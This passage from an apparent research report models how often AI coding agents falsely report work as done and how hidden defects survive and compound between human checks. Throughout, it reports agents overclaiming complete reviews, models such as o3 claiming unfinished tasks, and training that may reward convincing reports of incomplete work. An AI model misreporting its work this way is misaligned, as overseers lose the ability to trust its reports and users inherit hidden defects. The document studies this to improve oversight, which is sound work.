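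The same model can therefore have a very low or a very high *c*, depending on the work. A failed test produces a line of text that the model can copy into its summary, but an agent can report an unread file only if it has kept track of what it hasn't done. The defects that matter for long sessions are more like unread files than failed tests, because the defect rate counts only faults that got past the agent's own testing. The low figures are encouraging about candour, but they apply to the defects that a user was most likely to hear about anyway.

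### Checking a report against the record

Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in reports. It breaks a report into claims and compares each one with the record, guided by their four categories. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of their labelled reports. Of the claims it flagged, annotators had also judged 90.93% unfaithful (its precision), and it found 86.98% of all the unfaithful claims (its recall). When simply asked to find any unfaithful claims in the report, the same model reached 78.75% precision and 59.71% recall.

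Advani got much worse results from five older models judging customer-service transcripts. The score is the chance that a judge ranks a random false success as more suspect than a random real success, so guessing gives 0.5. No judge scored above 0.64, even with a full description of the task's requirements. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages, which false successes also have. A simple statistical classifier trained on past failures scored 0.83. The two studies used different tasks and models of different ages, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gap is due to checking one claim at a time.

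A detector of this kind lowers *c* less than its recall suggests. Suppose it had caught 87% of the false claims of full coverage in OverclaimBench, and that each catch had alerted the user to the defects behind the claim. It would have exposed about 626 of the 1,335 hidden defects. It would not have exposed the 273 behind silent omissions, because those reports contain no false statement to flag, or the 342 that agents missed after opening every file. That leaves *c* at about 0.42, which is still a large improvement and might justify a longer checking interval. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the detector works as well on these reports as on the ones its makers labelled. The makers also acknowledge that their labels may share the detector's errors.

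### Two values for the overclaim rate

These are the main measurements, with what each one divides by:

| Source | Misleading or hidden cases, as a share of | Rate | Estimates *c*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Planted defects that the agent missed | 78% | Yes, per defect |
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews | 80% | Yes, per job |
| Advani, AppWorld | Failed runs with a recorded verdict | 76% | Yes, per job, for older models |
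| Advani, tau2-bench | Failed runs, by type of task | 3% to 48% | Yes, per job, for customer service |
| OpenAI | Coding tasks with an impassable obstacle | 17% and 47% | Only for obvious failures |
| Yang and colleagues | All reports | 37% | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes in which a developer objected | 23% | No |

The running example uses 0.8 for the first agent because OverclaimBench gives roughly that value by either count. This value applies to large, tedious jobs in which skipped work leaves no trace in the result. A user who delegates small fixes with good tests should expect a lower value.

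The 0.2 for the second agent is an assumption, because no study has measured that rate per defect in long coding sessions. The rate in OverclaimBench would have been about this if the agents had spotted no more defects but had always admitted when their review was incomplete. The only defects without a warning would then have been the 342 that agents missed after opening every file, and 342 / 1,702 is 0.20. Honesty about coverage alone would not bring *c* down to zero, because an agent can't disclose a defect it has overlooked.

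Researchers know less about why reports are so often misleading. One hypothesis is that training rewards work that looks successful. If a grader sees mainly the final report, a convincing account of unfinished work can score higher than a frank one. Smyth and colleagues suggest this, and also that the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so the reward never taught them to distinguish doing the work from reporting it. They tested neither idea. OpenAI similarly writes that models may learn to trick fallible graders, citing o3, which sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't. It rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that impossible tasks were impossible. That model had a lower deception rate than o3, which fits the hypothesis, although the two models differ in other ways. If the training did help, the benefit doesn't seem to have carried over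 much to other kinds of tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, where the work was possible but long.

### What a report of "done" is worth

The probability that a clean report is false depends on *c* and on how likely the job was to contain a defect in the first place. The calculation below is original to this report.

Take a job of *n* steps with a defect rate of *p*. It is sound with chance *q* = (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Assume that the agent always reports a sound job as clean, and that it reports a defective job as clean with chance *c*, hiding everything or nothing. Clean reports then come from sound jobs with chance *q* and from defective jobs with chance *c* × (1 − *q*), so

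share of clean reports that are false = *c*(1 − *q*) / (*q* + *c*(1 − *q*)).

With *p* at 1%, 8% of clean reports on 10-step jobs are false if *c* is 0.8, and 2% are false if *c* is 0.2. At this length, clean reports from either agent are reliable enough for many purposes. At 100 steps, the false shares rise to 58% and 26%. At 300 steps, only 5% of jobs are sound, and the false shares are 94% and 80%.

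A clean report multiplies the odds that the job is defective by *c*. Before reading the report, the user of a 300-step job faces odds of about 19 to 1 that it has a defect. A clean report from the first agent lowers them to about 16 to 1, which hardly justifies the time spent reading it. A clean report from the second lowers them to about 4 to 1, a real improvement, but the user should still expect a defect. The second agent is four times as candid as the first at every job length. Its clean reports become less reassuring on longer jobs only because sound jobs become so rare.

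The result depends heavily on the defect rate. At 0.2%, the low end of the plausible range, more than half of 300-step jobs are sound, and the shares of clean reports that are false drop to 40% and 14%. At 5%, practically every clean report on a 300-step job is false. The assumption that the agent never raises a false alarm about sound work matters less. If it sometimes did, it would issue fewer true clean reports, and the share of false ones would rise a little.

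A long job may contain several defects, and the formula assumes that the agent hides them all or discloses at least one. Suppose instead that each defect has its own independent chance *c* of staying hidden. A step then adds a disclosed defect with chance *p*(1 − *c*), and the report is clean only if no step does:

share of clean reports that are false = 1 − [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))]ⁿ.

| Steps | Jobs with a defect | *c* = 0.8, hidden together | *c* = 0.8, hidden independently | *c* = 0.2, hidden together | *c* = 0.2, hidden independently |
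|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 58% | 55% | 26% | 18% |
| 300 | 95% | 94% | 91% | 80% | 45% |

The choice makes a large difference for the second agent but almost none for the first. The second agent discloses four out of five defects, so it will rarely hide three in a row.

The evidence suggests that overclaims tend to hide defects together. A single false claim to have read every file can hide all the defects in the files the agent skipped. Unfaithful claims also cluster within reports. The precision and recall of Yang and colleagues' detector imply that about a fifth of the claims in their test were unfaithful, and reports averaged nearly six claims. If unfaithful claims occurred independently, roughly 27% of reports of that length would have none, but 63% of the reports in the sample had none. Short reports and jobs that went badly overall must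 explain some of the clustering, but the difference is large.

Honest misses are probably different, because an agent that overlooks one awkward input won't necessarily overlook the next, although nobody seems to have measured this. The first agent hides defects mostly by overclaiming, so its figure at 300 steps is about 94%. If the defects the second agent hides are mainly ones it honestly missed, its figure should be closer to 45% than to 80%.

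## How many defects survive if nothing builds on them

We can estimate how many defects remain at the end of a session from the defect rate and the overclaim rate, if we assume that defects don't get worse with age. We again use the example of a 300-step job with a defect rate of 1%. We call the agent with an overclaim rate of 0.8 the *overclaiming agent* and the one with a rate of 0.2 the *candid agent*.

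### One check for each defect

In the simplest model, each checkpoint covers only the steps since the previous one, so every defect gets exactly one check. It survives if the report hides it and no inspection finds it:

survivors = *n* × *p* × (1 − catch rate) = *n* × *p* × *c* × (1 − *s* × *r*).

If the user reads only the agent's summary, this gives the same figures as before, 2.4 hidden defects for the overclaiming agent and 0.6 for the candid one. If the user also inspects half of the work and has a 60% chance of finding each defect there, *s* × *r* is 0.3 and both figures fall by 30%, to 1.7 and 0.4. Inspection only partly makes up for a bad report. A user who inspected all of the overclaiming agent's work at the same 60% rate would still miss 0.96 defects, more than the 0.6 that the candid agent's user misses by reading the report alone.

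The checking interval, *k*, does not appear in the formula. With ten checkpoints, each covers 30 steps and 0.3 expected defects. The overclaiming agent hides 0.24 of those, so the total is still 2.4. More frequent checks expose some defects sooner but don't expose more in total. The number of surviving defects grows in proportion to the length of the job, and the overclaiming agent always leaves four times as many as the candid one.

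### Later checks of earlier work

A defect often gets more than one chance to come to light. The report at step 200 may cover the whole session so far, or the agent may return to a file and mention something it left out before. Suppose that every checkpoint gives each remaining defect a fresh, independent chance of exposure, and that the user has every exposed defect fixed. With *m* evenly spaced checkpoints, the last of them at the end of the job, defects from the first stretch of work face *m* checks and those from the last stretch face one. Under summary-only oversight, a defect survives *j* checks with chance *c*ʲ, so

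survivors = (*n* × *p* / *m*) × (*c* + *c*² + … + *c*ᵐ).

With three checkpoints, the agent works in stretches of 100 steps, and each stretch adds one expected defect. With the overclaiming agent, an expected 0.51 defects survive from the first stretch, 0.64 from the second and 0.8 from the third, for a total of 1.95.

| Checkpoints | Interval (*k*) | Overclaiming agent | Candid agent | Difference | Ratio |
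|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 steps | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 100 steps | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 10 | 30 steps | 1.07 | 0.075 | 1.0 | 14 |

The last two columns show that as checks become rarer, overclaiming adds more extra defects (1.8 instead of 1.0), but the ratio of the overclaiming agent's survivors to the candid agent's falls from 14 to 4. The ratio falls because the candid agent's survivors increase by a larger factor. Few of its defects would survive a second report, so dropping from ten checkpoints to one multiplies its survivors by eight. The overclaiming agent's defects have about an even chance of surviving three reports in a row, so the same change only slightly more than doubles its survivors.

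If every surviving defect does about the same harm, the difference in the number of surviving defects is the better measure of how much a more candid agent helps. By that measure, overclaiming does more harm when intervals are longer, but making the interval ten times longer multiplies the harm by only 1.8.

If the job gets longer but the interval between checks stays fixed, the number of surviving defects levels off. With a checkpoint every 30 steps, the overclaiming agent has 1.07 surviving defects after 300 steps and 1.19 after 600, and the number never exceeds 1.2. At that level, each new stretch of work adds 0.3 defects, bringing the total to 1.5, and the next report exposes a fifth of them, or 0.3. The ceiling is *k* × *p* × *c* / (1 − *c*), which for the candid agent is 0.075. If each later check has a fresh chance of catching old defects, a user can delegate much longer jobs without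 accumulating more hidden defects, as long as the checks stay as frequent.

### When a report covers more work

So far we have assumed that a checkpoint catches the same share of defects however much work it covers. That is doubtful, partly because reports don't get longer in proportion to the work. A half-page summary can include most of what happened in 30 steps, but not in 300.

Suppose a report can cover only 100 steps, a limit invented for illustration, and defects in the remaining steps go unmentioned. On a 100-step job with one report at the end, the candid agent leaves 0.2 defects and the overclaiming agent 0.8, as before. On a 300-step job, the report covers only a third of the work. The candid agent now discloses 27% of its defects instead of 80% and leaves 2.2, while the overclaiming agent leaves 2.8. Tripling the job's length multiplies the candid agent's surviving defects by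 11 and the overclaiming agent's by 3.5.

The number of surviving defects can therefore grow faster than the amount of work, even when no defect leads to another. This can't continue indefinitely, because survivors can't outnumber the defects introduced. On very long jobs nearly every defect survives, so the number of survivors again grows in proportion to the work, and the two agents differ little. In practice the limit is less strict, because an honest agent can put the most serious problems first or write a longer report, although a longer report gives the user more to read.

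### Reviewers find less in larger changes

Human reviewers are the other reason to expect a lower catch rate. The best evidence comes from a 2019 experiment on code written by people, reported in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli gave 50 participants, mostly professional developers, three changes to an open-source text editor and planted extra defects in them. In the small change, reviewers saw 31 lines of new code with three defects. In the two large ones, they saw 233 lines with ten defects and 490 lines with nine.

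On average, reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones. Some defects are harder to spot than others, so the researchers also compared a single type, in which the code passes two values to a function in the wrong order. Reviewers found it 76% of the time in the small change. In one of the large changes, which had two such defects, they found each between 32% and 40% of the time. Reviewers had no time limit, but they spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change and only 3 to 7 on the large ones.

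Reviewers always saw the small change first, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. It probably doesn't explain much, because they did about as well on the swapped values in their third review as in their second. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the larger changes had overloaded reviewers or whether reviewers had put in less effort. The results also don't show how steeply the catch rate falls with size. The rate was 35% for both large changes, although one had twice as many lines as the other (much of it code that had only moved).

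The value of 0.6 used for *r* above is nearly the same as the small-change result. Lowering *r* to 0.35 raises the number of surviving defects from 1.7 to 2.0 for a user who inspects half of the overclaiming agent's work, and from 0.96 to 1.56 for one who inspects all of it. The size of a change has no effect for users who read only the report, and its effect grows with the share of the work a user inspects.

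Field data point the same way but are harder to interpret. An article on CMCrossroads describes a 2006 study at Cisco in which 50 developers did 2,500 reviews over ten months. The number of defects they found per line dropped sharply once a change exceeded 200 lines, and the article recommends an absolute maximum of 400. The company behind the study sold the review software that Cisco was using. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so some large changes may have had fewer per line to find.

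In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analyzed 330,343 pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) that each altered at least two files. Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by 8.7%, so ten more files would cut those odds by about 60%. The paper also cites an experiment in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file shown than in the last. Reviewers seem to run out of attention before they reach the end of a long list of files.

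However, Rahman and colleagues did not find that bugs rose steadily with the size of a change. They counted a file as buggy if the next change to it was a bug fix. By that measure, more than 60% of files were buggy in pull requests of two or three files, 35% in those of ten files, and more than 59% in those of over twenty. They suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. The measure is crude, since it labels 57% of files as buggy, and a bug fix may have nothing to do with the change before it. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that the shortest interval between inspections is best.

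### Reviews of agent-written changes

No published experiment seems to have planted defects in agent-written changes of different sizes and counted how many of the defects people found. The available data mostly covers which pull requests projects accept. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests and found that the rejected ones tended to be somewhat larger. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, cites another analysis in which larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent studied.

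Acceptance rates would drop as changes get larger even if the catch rate stayed constant, so they can't show whether the catch rate falls too. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing a defect, and a reviewer catches 44% of defects in changes of any size and rejects a change on finding one. The reviewer would reject 12% of 30-step changes and 73% of 300-step changes.

Merging is also an unreliable sign of code quality, according to *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), which ran a code-quality scanner over agent-written bug fixes that Python projects had merged. Most of the apparent differences in quality between agents reflected the size of their pull requests.

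We have more evidence on *s*, the chance that a human inspects the work at all, but it is inconsistent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the ag
pull requests it examined. AI tools alone reviewed most of the others, and a human took part in reviewing only 16% of the total. People sometimes read code without leaving a comment, so the share that a human inspected is probably higher.

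The choice of projects also matters. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare agents' pull requests with those written by people, humans took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's. But about a quarter of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with less than 2% on human work.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found much more human review. In their sample, the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human work. But in 40% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had assigned the work. They warn that agents' work appears to get either more or less independent review than human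 work, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. The developer does count when measuring the catch rate, because it doesn't matter who finds the defect.

If we treat these figures as values of *s* and keep *r* at 0.6, the overclaiming agent's survivors are 2.2 at 16% and 1.2 at 86%. The 1.2 figure assumes that every recorded review was a real inspection, which is generous. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that after developers at one software company adopted AI tools, their pull requests grew larger and each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. A growing share of the human reviews were approvals without any comment.

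The company's rates of reversing changes and of fixing them after merging stayed flat, which is the strongest evidence here that less human review does little harm. Better models, or the automated reviewers that had taken over much of the checking, may have made up for the reduced human review. But the rates would also have stayed flat if the extra defects were hard to notice, like the missing database indexes, because a team only reverses or fixes what it has noticed.

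### Defects that every check misses

The repeated-check model assumes that each report has an independent chance of disclosing a defect, but a defect may go undisclosed in the second report for the same reason as in the first. In the extreme case, the overclaiming agent discloses 20% of its defects in the first report after they arise and never discloses the other 80%. Then 2.4 defects survive whether the user reads one summary or ten.

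A middle case is more plausible. Suppose that half of the defects left out of a first report will never be disclosed, while the rest get a new chance of being disclosed in each later report. We keep the overall chance of disclosure in a first report the same as before, so the results with one checkpoint don't change. Each cell below gives the surviving defects for the overclaiming agent, then for the candid agent.

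| Checkpoints | Every report independent | Half of hidden defects stay hidden | All hidden defects stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 and 0.6 | 2.4 and 0.6 | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.95 and 0.25 | 2.04 and 0.41 | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.07 and 0.075 | 1.55 and 0.33 | 2.4 and 0.6 |

In the middle case, at least 1.2 defects survive with the overclaiming agent and 0.3 with the candid one, however many summaries the user reads. After ten checkpoints, the overclaiming agent leaves 4.7 times as many defects as the candid one, rather than 14 times. The finding that frequent checks greatly widen the relative gap between the two agents therefore depends on the reports being independent. The number of surviving defects in long jobs also no longer has an upper limit, because permanently hidden defects accumulate with every step.

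Nobody seems to have measured how often agents disclose in a second report what they left out of the first. The OverclaimBench results suggest they would often fail to. Agents there almost never reported a defect unless they had read all the evidence for it, so a second report based on the same reading would presumably have the same gaps. Agents also seem not to notice how much they have skipped. Smyth and colleagues found that agents claimed a complete review about as often when they had read less than a tenth of the material as when they had read nearly all of it. A later report is more likely to add something if the agent has opened new files or run the program in the meantime.

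Having another model check the work provides only a partly independent check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

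These tests used questions with a fixed set of answers. On 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but voting couldn't identify which one. A search for defects doesn't need a vote, because a user can check whether a single warning is true. Several different models could therefore expose more defects than one, though they would also raise more false alarms to look into.

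Human misses are correlated too. By our calculation from counts published by Baum and colleagues, the 38 reviewers who spotted the swapped values in the small change later found 43% of the swapped values in the large change, while the 12 who missed them found 8%. The numbers are small, but the gap is wide. Someone who has overlooked a certain kind of defect once is likely to overlook it again, so ten inspections by one person catch fewer defects than the formula predicts.

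The same reviewer may also become less careful over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests over a seven-month period. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that the rise in approvals remained after allowing for the size of the pull requests. Reviewers may have been right to relax if the agents had improved, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the agents' code quality. Approval of human-written pull requests did not rise over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

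The catch-rate formula also assumes that a misleading report does not affect the inspection that follows it. In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco study, the author had annotated the code beforehand to explain the changes, and reviewers found hardly any defects in that code. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had led reviewers to confirm the stated changes and look no further. The company examined 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because many reviewers had disputed the notes or looked well beyond them.

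An agent's report resembles such notes, but writing it doesn't reliably lead the agent to find its own mistakes. If a report that everything works makes the user inspect less closely, *r* is lowest for the defects that the report omits.

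## How the estimate changes when later work builds on a defect

The survival estimates above count every defect equally, regardless of age. But an early defect can take far more work to fix at the end of a job than at the start, because by then the agent has built other things on top of it. In that case, late checks lead to more repair work than early ones, even if they catch the same number of defects.

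### How one wrong choice spreads

Suppose an agent is building a booking system for a chain of clinics. At step 10 it creates the appointments table and stores each start time in local time without a time zone. In its progress file, which tells later sessions where the work stands, it writes that all times are in UTC. The tests pass because they all use a London clinic in winter, when local time and UTC are the same.

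At step 11, fixing the fault means changing one column and one line of notes. By step 150, the agent has added reminder emails, a calendar export and a daily report, relying on the note each time. Fixing the fault then means correcting those three features as well as the table, and working out the time zone of every appointment already stored. If the agent has also used the export as a pattern for two newer features, it has copied the fault into those too.

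This example is invented, but agents do build on earlier defects. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI product for which Codex wrote all the code, and reports that Codex copies the patterns it finds in a repository, including poor ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) lists stored schemas, half-finished edits and early hypotheses among the things agents reuse as if they were correct. The resulting work can be internally consistent and still wrong. An engineer at Anthropic told a planning agent to leave out technical details because a mistake in the plan would carry through into everything built from it.

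An early fix can also make later fixes fail by changing too much or too little. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) had agents fix series of related bugs in the same code. In one series, the correct fix changed four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. The next bug involved two of those three, and all eight of its tests failed. In another series, the agent changed only two of the five files that needed changing, and a later fix failed a test even though the agent had edited the right file correctly.

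For software written by people, the evidence that older defects take more work to fix is mixed. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (2016) found no evidence of this in its data, and suggests that modern tools and methods may have made it easier to revise old parts of a system. Martini and Bosch, in *On the interest of architectural technical debt*, found that some design shortcuts are "contagious", so that the extra work they cause grows faster over time, possibly exponentially. Both findings can be true if most defects stay where they are and a few spread. The earlier count of surviving defects is enough for those that don't spread, but the extra work caused by one that does can grow steadily or compound.

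### If the cost grows steadily with age

If each further step adds the same amount of work to fixing a defect, the average work per fix depends on the average exposure. We can calculate that exposure from the checking interval and the catch rate.

A defect arises on average halfway between two checkpoints, so it is *k*/2 steps old at the next one. If every checkpoint has the same independent chance of catching it, the average number of checkpoints needed is 1 / catch rate, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a six. The first comes after *k*/2 steps and each of the others after another *k*, so

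mean exposure = *k*/2 + *k* × (1 / catch rate − 1) = *k* × (1 / catch rate − 1/2).

With the overclaiming agent and summary-only oversight, the catch rate is 0.2 and the mean exposure is 4.5 × *k*, or 45 steps if the user checks every 10 steps and 450 if the user checks every 100. These exposures are nine times as long as they would be if every defect were found at the next check, which would give means of 5 and 50 steps. For the candid agent, the means are 7.5 and 75 steps.

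Suppose one later step in ten builds on the defect and has to be redone. With a check every 100 steps, the average defect then leads to 45 steps of rework if the agent overclaims, compared with five if it is honest. With a check every 10 steps, the figures are 4.5 and 0.5. A longer interval increases rework for both agents, but only in proportion to the interval.

Lowering the overclaim rate, *c*, reduces mean exposure much more when the rate is high. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts exposure from 9.5 × *k* to 4.5 × *k*, while a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts it only from 0.75 × *k* to 0.61 × *k*. Inspection also helps more with the overclaiming agent than with the candid one. If the user inspects the work at half of the checkpoints and finds 60% of the defects there, exposure falls by 61%, to 1.8 × *k*, for the overclaiming agent and by 12% for the candid agent.

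In the earlier case where half of the hidden defects are never found, a user who reads only reports never learns of 40% of the overclaiming agent's defects. Later work can build on those defects for as long as people keep working on the code.

### If the cost compounds

We now assume that copies of a fault produce further copies. A defect's *size* is the work needed to fix it and everything built on it, and a new defect has a size of 1. The size grows by a proportion *g*, the compounding rate, with each step. We set *g* to 1% for illustration, which doubles the size about every 70 steps.

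Between two checkpoints, each hidden defect grows by a factor of (1 + *g*)ᵏ, which is 2.7 for an interval of 100 steps. If 100 defects, each doing one unit of damage, reach a checkpoint, the overclaiming agent's report leaves 80 of them hidden. By the next checkpoint, those 80 do 216 units of damage, more than twice what all 100 did at the first.

To get the average size at discovery, let *A* be a defect's average size when it reaches its first checkpoint. The report discloses it there with chance 1 − *c*. With chance *c* × (1 − *c*) it comes to light one checkpoint later, when it is (1 + *g*)ᵏ times as large, and so on. Adding up these possibilities gives

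average size at discovery = *A* × (1 − *c*) × [1 + *c*(1 + *g*)ᵏ + (*c*(1 + *g*)ᵏ)² + …].

Each term in the brackets is the previous one multiplied by *c*(1 + *g*)ᵏ. The sum is finite only if

*c* × (1 + *g*)ᵏ < 1,

and the average size is then *A* × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *c*(1 + *g*)ᵏ). Manrubia and Zanette, in *Stochastic multiplicative processes with reset events*, derived the same condition for any quantity that multiplies by a fixed factor at each turn unless a random event resets it. Here a turn is one checking interval and the reset is the discovery of the defect. If the user also inspects the work, 1 − catch rate takes the place of *c*.

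When *g* is 1%, the average stays finite up to an overclaim rate of 91% with a check every 10 steps, 37% with a check every 100 and 5% with a check every 300. To keep it finite at the same *g*, the interval between checks has to stay below about 22 steps for the overclaiming agent and about 161 for the candid one.

| Checking interval | Average size at discovery, overclaiming agent | Candid agent | Every defect caught at the next check |
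|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 20 steps | 9.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 steps | No limit | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 150 steps | No limit | 16.8 | 2.3 |
| 200 steps | No limit | No limit | 3.2 |

When later work builds on a defect, longer delegation does make overclaiming disproportionately harmful. If the interval between checks doubles from 10 to 20 steps, the size of the overclaiming agent's defects at discovery grows fivefold, while the candid agent's hardly grow at all. Inspecting half of the overclaiming agent's work, again at a 60% success rate, would raise its limit from 22 steps to 58.

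These limits are all roughly inversely proportional to *g*. If *g* were 0.1% per step, the overclaiming agent's limit would be 223 steps instead of 22, which is long enough for many ordinary sessions.

### What an average without a limit means

An average without a limit keeps rising for as long as people build on the code, though no defect ever becomes infinitely large. With a check every 30 steps, just past the overclaiming agent's limit, that agent's average defect reaches a size of 3.0 over 300 steps of work, 6.3 over 600 and 23 over 1,200. The candid agent's average stays at about 1.3 throughout. The number of defects the overclaiming agent hides still levels off at 1.2, as it did without compounding, but their combined size keeps growing.

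A few old defects account for most of this increase. The overclaiming agent's median defect has grown to about 2.5 times its original size when it is found. But about one in 87 of its defects goes undetected through 20 reports, and by then it has grown almost 400-fold.

Such extremes make the average hard to measure. Manrubia and Zanette show that the sizes follow a power law, a distribution in which huge values are rare but too common to ignore. For the overclaiming agent, intervals between about 11 and 22 steps give a finite average but an infinite variance. A user who averaged the repair work from a few sessions would usually see none of the worst cases and conclude that the interval was safe.

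### Sessions end, and work is finite

In the running example, the user reads one report after 300 steps. By then the average defect has grown to 6.3 times its original size with either agent, because neither has reported anything earlier. If the code is a script that nobody will use again, compounding adds nothing to the case against overclaiming. The overclaiming agent still hides four times as many defects, but they are no larger than the candid agent's.

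Most code remains in use after the session that produced it. The next session starts from the same files and progress notes, and hidden defects keep growing from the size they had reached. The model therefore depends on how much work people and agents do on top of a defect, not on when a particular session stopped.

Compounding also has to slow down eventually, because an agent can't spoil more than one step's work per step. If a new defect takes one step to fix and the repair grows by 1% with each further step, the repair will take 100 steps after about 460 steps of work. At that point each new step adds a full step of repair, so from then on the repair can grow only linearly. This limit would help the user little, since the repair would already take a hundred times as much work as it would have at first.

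### Agents sometimes repair old faults

An agent that fixes old defects as it works gives them less time to spread. If each old defect had about a 1% chance per step of being found and fixed, repairs would cancel growth of 1% per step, and there would be no limit on the interval between human checks.

Agents appear to fall well short of a 1% repair rate per step. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents extend a software feature in stages without telling them when a stage had failed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, or about 3.5% of all stages after a failure. That would match 1% per step only if a stage took three or four steps. Stages surely took more, since the reference solution for a typical stage changed 426 lines of source code.

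Agents usually fixed an error once they noticed it, so repair depended mainly on noticing. A user who tells the agent that something is wrong can therefore expect a much higher repair rate. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which followed individual test failures through later work, also describes errors building up faster than agents could fix them.

### Modular code limits the spread

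Well-separated code can confine a defect. If a defect can't spread beyond one module, and correcting that whole module would take five times as much work as the original fix, then the defect can't grow beyond five times its original size, however long it stays hidden.

Lopopolo's team divided each part of the product into layers that could depend on one another in only one direction, and automatic checks rejected any code that violated this. Other rules required the agent to validate data on entry, so that it could not build on a guess about the data's format. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code by hand. They later replaced this with regular background runs in which Codex looked for code that broke the rules and proposed small corrections.

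Rules like these catch violations of structure much better than errors of meaning. A check that the appointments column holds a valid time won't detect a time that is wrong by an hour. Every module that handles appointments has to read that column, so the error reaches all of them without breaking any rule. Modularity helps least with shared schemas, interfaces and progress notes.

With good structure, it might still be that only a small share of defects can spread. The average damage per defect would then be much lower over any stretch of work. The threshold would stay the same, because even if only one defect in twenty compounds at 1% per step, those defects eventually account for most of the average.

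### Large faults are easier to notice

The compounding model's least plausible assumption is that a defect has the same chance of staying hidden at every checkpoint, however large it has grown. A wrong time zone in one table is easy to miss, but a user will probably hear about it once reminders, calendars and reports are all wrong.

However, the cause of an obvious failure can still be hard to find. *Bug propagation and debugging in asymmetric software structures* argues that a faulty component is easy to locate when only its immediate neighbours fail and hard to locate when the failure spreads further. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent working alone built a video game maker in which characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the controls. The failure was obvious at once, but a broken connection deep in the code caused it, and nothing visible on screen indicated where the fault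 was.

A fault can also become harder to recognise as it spreads, because the code around it starts to match it. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, describe an agent working on PDAL, a library for processing three-dimensional point data. The agent saw a "not a number" result where the documentation specified zero. It accepted the result because the result matched the code inherited from the previous release, and it stopped with more than three hours of its time left.

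Suppose instead that larger defects are easier to detect. A simple model treats a defect of size *S* as *S* separate faults, any of which may reveal it. The chance that a report hides the defect is then *c*ˢ instead of *c*. For the overclaiming agent, this chance is 80% for a new defect, 33% at size 5 and 11% at size 10.

This removes the unlimited growth. With a check every 100 steps, a hidden defect grows 2.7-fold between checkpoints, so the expected damage shrinks once the defect's chance of staying hidden at a check falls below 1 / 2.7, or 37%. The overclaiming agent's defects reach that point at a size of about 4.5. There is a similar point for any catch rate that rises towards 100% as defects grow, but it comes at a larger size when the interval between checks is longer. The figures below are for a defect that arises midway between two checkpoints, with *g* still at 1%.

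| Checking interval | Average size at discovery, overclaiming agent | Candid agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 steps | 5.9 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 300 steps | 35 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| 600 steps | 113 | 20 | 5.7 |

Every average is now finite, but overclaiming still raises the average by a larger ratio as the interval grows from 10 to 300 steps. At the longer of these intervals, the overclaiming agent's defects are still small enough to have a fair chance of escaping the first check, and they are very large by the next one. The ratio falls again at 600 steps because nearly every defect is too large to miss at the first check.

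Models of growth in other fields behave the same way. *Zipf's law before the monetary economy and written administration* (2026) models the sizes of ancient Japanese burial mounds as growth that stops at random. When the chance of stopping is constant, the sizes follow a power law with a long tail of giant mounds, but giant mounds are much rarer when that chance rises over time.

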